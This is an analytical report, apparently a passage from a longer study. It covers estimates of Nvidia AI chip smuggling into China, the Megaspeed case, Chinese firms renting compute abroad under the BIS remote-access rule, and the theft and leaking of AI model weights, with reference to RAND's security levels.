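Two earlier estimates give lower totals. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts the number of chips diverted in 2024 at about 140,000, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, adds a simulation for 2025 and reaches a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI dates the ChinaTalk article to April 2025, apparently by mistake, since the article discusses the Super Micro charges of March 2026.

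| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| Both years, chips | 378,000 (the two combined) | 466,000 |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Both years, H100-equivalents | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The medians for both years differ by about 23% in chips and 47% in H100-equivalents, so much of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers moved. For 2024, Epoch assumed that 83% of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67%, with the rest being weaker A100s. For 2025, Epoch assumed that about half were B200s or B300s, a larger share than in Zakaria's model. Zakaria also counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as a full H100, so the total of 452,000 is higher than the sum of the two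 rows above it.

These estimates are not independent, so their overlap is only limited evidence that they are accurate. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from the same paper. An error in the assumed number of sellers would affect all three estimates.

CNAS considered two kinds of smuggling. In the first, many small traders buy chips through shell companies. In the second, a few firms pose as cloud providers, order tens of thousands of chips and send on between 40% and 99% of them. CNAS estimated a 95% chance that the first kind operated in 2024 and a 20% chance that the second did. The largest allegations since then concern big purchasers that claimed to need data-centre hardware, which looks more like the second kind. One such case can change estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000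 after the Super Micro news.

Smuggled chips' share of China's computing power depends on whether the total includes chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk counts 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which about a million are rented abroad. Smuggled chips make up 16% of that total, but 25% of the hardware inside China. The one-third figure also refers to hardware inside China.

### Evidence since April 2026

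The newest estimate is much higher. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the restricted Nvidia hardware that had reached China draws more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. The firm did not publish a number of chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divided that figure by each chip's power rating to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s.

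Those numbers are too high if the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and the rest of each server. Grunewald (2026) writes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the servers in the Super Micro case would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Epoch counts about 80,000 chips in that case, so each would have needed at least 1.25 kilowatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million chips, which is still above Epoch's upper bound of roughly 1.1 million, although SemiAnalysis may include chips that arrived in 2026. It is hard to give the 1.5-gigawatt figure much weight without a published method.

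A second report, from The Information, concerns a single network. It alleges that companies in China and Singapore helped move about 240,000 chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China. The chips were worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify this, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. The alleged number is larger than the total in Epoch's case list, but it may overlap with the Megaspeed allegations, so adding it to the list could count some chips twice.

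Customs statistics provide a check that does not rely on informants. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia but much less reason to mislabel them on arrival in China, where customs officers do not enforce US rules. At about $35,000 a chip, roughly the price in the Lui order if each server held eight, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to about 90,000 chips. Some of the gap may not be smuggling, since customs offices also disagree for innocent reasons, such as recording goods in transit under different countries.

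Outside researchers can trace only a small part of the modelled total through trade records. C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million in total through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. That would buy fewer than 400 H100s at the same price.

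### What the middlemen earn

Epoch's case list gives both a manufacturer's price and a resale price for two large deals by brokers.

| Deal | Manufacturer's price | Resale price | Difference | Mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | About $50 million | $103 million | $53 million | 106% |
| 4,800 chips | $180 million | $230 million | $50 million | 28% |

The buyers paid almost the same price per chip, about $51,500 in the first deal and $47,900 in the second. A third broker handled an order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. The margins in the first two deals differ mainly because the manufacturer's price was about $25,000 a chip in the first and $37,500 in the second. The $50 million figure for the first deal is approximate and may not be what the broker paid. At $35,000 a chip, the mark-up on that deal would have been about 47%.

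The difference is not net profit, because it has to cover freight, relabelling, shell companies, payments to insiders and any goods that officials seize. The brokers also share it with others along the route.

CNAS found a lower typical mark-up, with a median resale price of 1.3 times the list price across the press reports it collected. That implies a gross profit of about $9,000 a chip. Smugglers of 100,000 chips a year would make a gross profit of $900 million, more than 16 times the $55 million that BIS had for export enforcement in 2024. The same margin on Epoch's 466,000 chips would come to about $4.2 billion over two years. This estimate is rough because a B200 costs more than an H100 and an A100 costs less.

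Much of the money paid for smuggled chips goes to companies that may have done nothing wrong. In the second deal, the manufacturer's price accounts for $180 million of the $230 million the buyer paid. A chip designer or server maker earns its usual revenue whether a server stays in Malaysia or moves on to China. US law makes a violation criminal only if it is wilful, which CNAS argues gives exporters an incentive to do only the minimum checking needed to stay out of legal trouble.

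Owners of smuggled servers can also rent them out inside China. According to Chinese financing documents that Grunewald describes, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, the distributor earns rent for as long as the servers work, whereas a broker is paid once.

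### Why the controls create a price gap

If anyone could ship an H100 to China, traders would buy where it was cheap and sell where it was dear until the two prices differed by little more than freight. A licence requirement stops lawful traders from doing this. Chinese buyers then compete for the chips that get through, and the price rises until it covers the costs and risks of smuggling. (Controls on conflict minerals tend to have the opposite effect and push down the price of uncertified ore.)

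The gap between purchase and resale prices also limits the share of goods a smuggler can lose before losing money. Ignoring other costs, someone who buys for $100 and sells for $130 breaks even after losing 23% of the goods. If the resale price rises to $200, they can lose half. Better enforcement should reduce the number of chips that arrive, but it also raises the reward for each one that does. The modest mark-ups of 2024 suggest that smuggling was fairly easy then.

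Black-market prices seem to have risen since. Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they had doubled in recent months. Ordinary prices were rising too, so the smugglers' margin may not have grown as fast.

The H20's history supports the idea that the controls drive the trade. Black-market sales surged after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, and demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when it lifted the restriction in July. The Chinese government then discouraged H20 imports, and it is unclear whether the black market recovered. Chinese restrictions on H20s and H200s can create scarcity just as American ones do.

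A gap this large also requires a lack of good substitutes, since few buyers would pay a smuggler's premium if Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, could supply comparable chips in quantity. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, with chips that trail Nvidia's by three to four years.

### What the buyer gains

A buyer in China who pays $50,000 for a smuggled H100 that costs $35,000 elsewhere can still get computing performance more cheaply than by buying the H20s Nvidia was allowed to sell there. Epoch AI estimates that lawful H20 imports cost almost $18 billion for about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or about $80,000 each. A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the raw computing performance of one H100, along with the power and networking to run them.

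The comparison is less favourable for a company that mainly runs finished models. That work depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better for this than the H100. The premium is therefore easiest to justify for training. A laboratory may also save months by not rewriting software for Chinese chips. CNAS found only two models trained on Chinese chips among 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025.

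None of this gain shows up in the middlemen's margins, and the value to a military user may never appear as money at all.

### Nvidia's position

For years Nvidia said that nobody had shown its chips were being diverted. In July 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. It also called data centres built from smuggled products a losing proposition, technically and economically, because it services and supports only authorised products.

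The argument about support has some merit. Large training runs use thousands of chips at once, and a failed part can interrupt the work. ChinaTalk also questions how much smuggled hardware is usable in large clusters without Nvidia's help. If much of it sits idle or breaks down, a total in H100-equivalents overstates what China has gained.

But buyers have paid more than the list price even though they know they will not get Nvidia's support. Some can get repairs elsewhere. Firms in Shenzhen say they service up to 500 smuggled chips a month, according to Particle.news' *Over $1 Billion of Nvidia AI Chips Smuggled Into China*. That is up to 6,000 a year, a small number compared with Epoch's total.

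By autumn 2026 Nvidia had shifted to arguing that the diversion was small. After a security firm identified 32 B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, a spokesperson put the diversion in recent court cases at less than half of one per cent and called it "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already has, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Half a per cent of 20 million chips would be 100,000, so the claim could be true of the court cases, but it is weak evidence of how much smuggling goes undetected. The comparison with China's own computing power is harder to defend. By Epoch's count, the publicly alleged cases alone, most of them still unproven, come to about a quarter of what China had bought lawfully or made itself by the end of 2025.

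On 3 December 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling after long denying it. IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'* reports that Huang said he first suspected diversion "around 2025".

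Huang did not concede that Nvidia had broken the law. He said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He also told the committee in writing that he did not think Nvidia had supplied controlled chips to any buyer it suspected of diversion, Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China* reports. The known cases partly fit this account, since they all involve false end users and intermediaries. But prosecutors in Keelung have charged one of Nvidia's own managers.

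In the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having lied about smuggling when it was already front-page news. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after the customer blocked some inspections, but told the Financial Times a month later that it had no evidence of diversion. A blocked inspection does not prove that chips went to China, and Huang told the senators that Nvidia had still found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any.

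## How can a company barred from buying chips use them abroad?

A Chinese company that cannot lawfully buy Nvidia's B200 can use B200s in Japan or Indonesia by renting them over the internet. An engineer in Shanghai can reserve servers, upload training data and code, and then download the trained weights.

Renting lets the company use the chips without diverting them, because they stay with their authorised buyer in an authorised country. A renter has less freedom than an owner, since it cannot resell the chips and the operator can end the contract. Some military uses also need hardware on site. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, gives autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as examples, but considers rented chips more than sufficient for training frontier models and analysing intelligence.

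Renting chips abroad probably gives Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling does. ChinaTalk estimated that they rent about a million H100-equivalents, roughly twice its figure for smuggled chips. Tan describes some of the deals. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, where many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

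### Why renting was allowed

US export controls apply when someone sends goods, software or technology abroad. BIS guidance, which WilmerHale quotes, was that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS held this position for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

Since late 2023, exporters had needed a licence to ship AI chips to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China, but BIS did not say whether renting out the chips counted. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* reports that in May 2025 BIS extended some "catch-all" controls, which depend on the end use or user, to companies that rent out computing power.

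The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would let BIS regulate remote use directly. The House of Representatives passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but it has not become law. BIS had supported the bill, which suggests that its officials doubted they already had this power.

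### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, shows how hard it can be to tell renting from smuggling. It buys Nvidia servers, installs them in data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out their computing power. Alibaba leases capacity at many of its sites, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which repeats findings by Bloomberg. If all the chips stayed at those sites, Megaspeed was running the kind of business BIS had long tolerated. US investigators want to know whether some of the chips went on to China.

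The suspicion rests largely on the difference between the number of chips Megaspeed imported and the number Nvidia catalogued at its sites. Malaysian and Indonesian customs records show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips, according to a Bloomberg passage that Epoch AI quotes. The difference is about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports.

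Part of this gap could be innocent, because the counts may not cover the same dates and new servers can spend months in a warehouse. But delays could explain all of it only if more than a third of the chips were idle or out of sight, and the company earns money only when its chips are running.

Megaspeed's accounts are also odd. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, but its cash-flow statement for 2024 records only $844,555 of investment, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Someone presumably supplied the servers on credit or paid for them in advance, and a careful seller would want to find out who did.

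The company register is little help with that. Megaspeed belongs to Swiftdata, another Singaporean company, and both list the same two Singapore citizens as their only officers. C4ADS (2026) describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Media reports say that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, stopped being managing director in late 2023. But US officials say she was chief executive in June 2025, and the company says she left that August.

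The US Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their investigation in November 2026. Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's site in Singapore and interviewed Huang. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments announced no charges, and they did not publish the result of the inspection. It could have accounted for few of the 136,000 chips, because those had arrived in Malaysia and Indonesia.

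Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list that month, but this may not have stopped the purchases. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the partisan American site RedState, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying that Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards. He also asked whether the ban covered subsidiaries such as Speedmatrix in Malaysia. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through other companies, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* explains, so a ban works only if those companies apply it too.

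Nvidia says it has found no proof of diversion, and Megaspeed says it complies with US controls. Megaspeed has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation, according to Ekonomist's *Nvidia'daki "casusluk" depremi büyüyor*. It has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. An independent count of serial numbers could settle much of the dispute.

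Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its investigation of Megaspeed concerns Singaporean law. Police and customs officers began examining several companies in February 2025 and investigated Megaspeed and Huang over possible false declarations when buying servers, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the authorities had released Huang because they had no basis for further prosecution, but were still investigating Megaspeed.

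Malaysia's trade ministry and customs officers are checking whether Speedmatrix re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Speedmatrix could import chips without a permit. Since July 2025, however, sending American AI chips out of Malaysia has required an export permit, and the ministry says it never granted Speedmatrix one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*.

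At the end of November, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips with a possible connection to Huang came to light in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that financing documents link the rack to a facility associated with Huang. Gigabyte has not named its customer, so the rack does not show that Megaspeed diverted anything.

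On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to the Entity List. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained that they were not yet listed, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). BIS will by default refuse any licence to supply them. The listing restricts their future purchases but does not establish where the 50,000 chips are.

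### The rule on remote access

Four days before that listing, BIS's interim final rule had added section 744.24 to the export regulations. Under this section, a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to covered companies, directly or through an intermediary. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. BIS decides applications case by case.

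Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 750 H100s reach the threshold. The table uses the more exact figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
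| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

It takes 758 H100s to reach the limit, and at the price in the Lui order, the 95 servers holding them would cost about $27 million. That is a low threshold for companies that train large models. Tencent's 15,000 B200s total 540 million TPP, or 45 times the limit, and INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about seven times the limit if they were B200s. A company that stayed just under the limit with 757 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, even if each chip sustained a thousand trillion operations a second. It could still use the chips to adapt an existing model or serve one to customers.

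BIS counts "linked data centres" together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. An operator with ten such sites therefore cannot put 700 H100s at each for Chinese customers and count each site separately.

The control also still applies after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs its authorisation. The rule covers whoever holds the chips, including an operator that did not import them.

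Companies need no licence if the computing power is only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks products in an online shop or videos on a social network. The system must do nothing else and must not generate new content, and the companies must report the arrangement to BIS.

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. WilmerHale point out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition these licences would lift, so the clearest threat to an operator is that it will be unable to buy more chips.

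BIS also believes that some rentals were already unlawful. It now reads the 2023 wording, "for an entity", as covering a data centre where a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. A centre that has 20,000 H100s and rents 8,000 to a Chinese company passes this older test, because the company has only 40% of the computing power, but it exceeds the new threshold more than tenfold. A centre that has 1,000 H100s and rents 600 to a Chinese company fails the older test but is below the new threshold.

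The rule's legal basis is uncertain because Congress has not passed the bill that would clearly authorise it. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

### Can customers get around it?

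Splitting demand among unrelated operators looks possible on a small scale. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators, none of which would see the other nine contracts. Using all 7,000 to train one model would be harder, because the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly and links between distant buildings are slow. Joining the sites might also make them count as linked data centres, if anyone found out. Copies of a finished model are much easier to spread across operators, because each copy can run alone.

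But splitting rentals across sites could not preserve the whole trade. A million H100-equivalents would need more than 1,300 sites, each just below the threshold and serving no other covered customer.

Hiding ownership is probably the easier way around the rule. A customer can rent through a shell company and use a virtual private network to hide its engineers' location. BIS expects chip sellers to obtain the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This gives the seller and the data centre a reason to ask questions, but the answers still come from the customer. After years of attention from journalists and two governments, there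 is still no clear public account of who ultimately owns Megaspeed.

What a data centre operator can learn about the use of its site depends on its role. A landlord that leases out space and power knows how much electricity its tenant draws, but may know nothing about the tenant's customers. A cloud operator that owns the servers knows how many chips each account is using and who pays the bill. The number of chips a customer rents is therefore fairly easy to establish, but the recommender exception also depends on what the chips are used for. Tan writes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, partly for privacy, though they have the technical ability. An operator that does not monitor the work would have to take the customer's word that a cluster is being used to rank videos and not to train a language model.

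A Chinese company could also rent chips in US data centres. National Law Review explains that section 744.24 does not cover these data centres, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. Tan suspects that Chinese companies have preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home. They may accept that risk if foreign capacity becomes scarce.

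### How host countries and companies have responded

Singapore has offered to help with US checks. Wong said the government knows exactly how the chips in Singapore's data centres are deployed, and that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. HeadTopics gives 2025 figures consistent with this, with Singapore accounting for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales but using only 1% of the chips. Knowing where the chips in Singapore are does not help to trace the rest. Singapore is also seeking assured access to chips for its own legitimate companies.

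Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should comply with the rule and that the government would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it understood the requirements. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips, and later asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks. The Rakyat Post reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports, which appears to conflict with the permit requirement of July 2025.

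Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that earlier in November, Nvidia had told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers. A 51% share would satisfy the older test but not the new threshold. After the rule took effect, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Some projects may need new customers. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* describes A201, a Malaysian data centre that was expected to supply a Chinese technology company and is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers.

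### Is rented access easier to cut off?

One argument for having tolerated rentals is that an operator can cut off a customer, whereas a smuggled server in Shenzhen may run for years. Tan describes cloud controls as something the United States could use quickly, but only once, if China's AI development became more threatening. US intelligence agencies may also learn what Chinese developers are doing while the rentals continue.

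The argument is sound for future computing power, but closing an account does not recover weights the customer has already downloaded. Closing the account also requires the operator's cooperation, and an operator in Malaysia with a seven-year contract has good reason to resist unless it needs more American chips. Cutting off rentals could also increase smuggling, since companies that lose access abroad may be willing to pay more for chips inside China.

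Data centre landlords can end this access quickly. Bridge Data Centres removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites in February 2026. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* reports that on 24 November, the day after the Entity List decision, DayOne began telling lenders that it would end Speedmatrix's lease on 18 megawatts of capacity within 90 days. *DayOne Reportedly Cut Ties With Speedmatrix* reports that Malaysia's investment agency will also advise other data centres not to host any of the seven listed companies.

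But evicting a cloud company is different from closing a customer's account, because the tenant may own the servers. Eighteen megawatts could power about 14,000 chips at 1.25 kilowatts each. If Speedmatrix has filled that space with its own hardware, it will have to move, store or sell the servers, and investigators will have to find out where they go.

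## How can model weights be stolen, and how would a theft be recognised?

A thief can copy model weights for almost nothing, and the owner's file stays in place. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and estimates that such a model takes up terabytes of storage. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold one terabyte.

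The owner cannot recall a stolen copy. A court can order the thief to delete the file, but the order is close to useless once someone has posted the weights on a file-sharing network.

### What a thief still needs

According to RAND, someone holding stolen weights also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers of numbers fit together, to use them. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees have to know it and an engineer can memorise it. A thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights file.

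The computing power to run a stolen model on a small scale is affordable. A model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill twelve and a half chips. Two servers with eight chips each could run the model with some memory to spare. At the roughly $50,000 per chip that Chinese buyers have paid to brokers, the 16 chips would cost about $800,000, or about 1% of GPT-4's reported training cost.

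A small team could run a stolen model on two servers, but a company with millions of customers, or a government that wanted to run thousands of copies at once, would need thousands of chips. Chip controls therefore limit what a thief can do with stolen weights, though they would hardly hinder an intelligence agency with a few narrow uses in mind.

The thief also needs engineers who can write software to spread the model across the chips and keep it running. These engineers would have to replace the search tools and other programs the developer built around the model. They could leave out its safeguards, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out, and the developer would not see what they used the model for.

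Stolen weights also lose value over time, as the developer trains a successor and other companies publish models that anyone can download. The thief gains only the advantage the stolen model has over the best one available without stealing. A copy of GPT-4 would have been very valuable in 2023 but would be worth very little now. The thief can train the stolen model further, but that takes more chips and better engineers than running it does.

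Stolen methods may stay valuable for longer than stolen weights, because a rival can apply them to its own next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers this kind of knowledge, which is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can learn some of it from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Most publicly known cases involve this kind of material.

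### RAND's five security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to obtain weights, from exploiting unpatched software and tricking employees to bribery and armed break-ins. It also defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
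|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult; two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers, who can each run more than 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data; four independent layers |
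| 5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights stored on a network with no outside connection; eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, partly because some of the equipment did not exist. *Securing AI Model Weights* has since led to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres.

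RAND's experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 and disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also said the number of employees with access to weights had to fall to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.

RAND calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". No inspector certifies a company at level 3, so any rating depends on the judgement of whoever makes it.

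### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the report cited two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. The assessments are not public.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper on the record that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic had also conceded in an August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). The company added that no leading developer had reached the level required.

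A rating of 3 would mean that a company can probably keep out a criminal gang but not a determined foreign intelligence service. A rating just below 3 is worrying because level 3 is the first at which RAND expects protection against a company's own employees, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at level 2.

Anthropic replied that protecting the most advanced models from states was a national-security problem that companies and government had to work on together. It said it had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and tightened the rules for using its development computers, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli account of the report. OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, ProtoThema reports.

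Companies have put such work off partly because six weeks is a long time in this industry. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to The Indian Express. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that staff had complained about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and that some came to think managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security, and one person said that it reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August.

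Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more. The argument for requiring this is that a company bears the whole cost of a six-week delay, but much of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

### What thieves and leakers have taken

Two leaks of complete model weights are publicly known, and both apparently began with people who were allowed to have the files. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights of models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta asked websites to take copies down, with little effect.

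In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a commercial model from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model. RAND counts the two incidents as at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

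In the best-known criminal case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023, while pursuing positions at two Chinese technology companies. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists material on Google's own AI chips and the systems built around them, its systems for other companies' chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Someone with these documents would know a good deal about how to build the computing systems that produce AI models, but would not have a trained model.

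A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* says this is above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned the engineer's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sentence seems light compared with the value AI companies place on such material.

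In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record private conversations. OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Executives discussed research and unpublished technical progress there, according to ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. Prosecutors have not accused Alfozan of taking weights. They also have not established that any recording reached a foreign government, according to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*. No court has tested the allegations.

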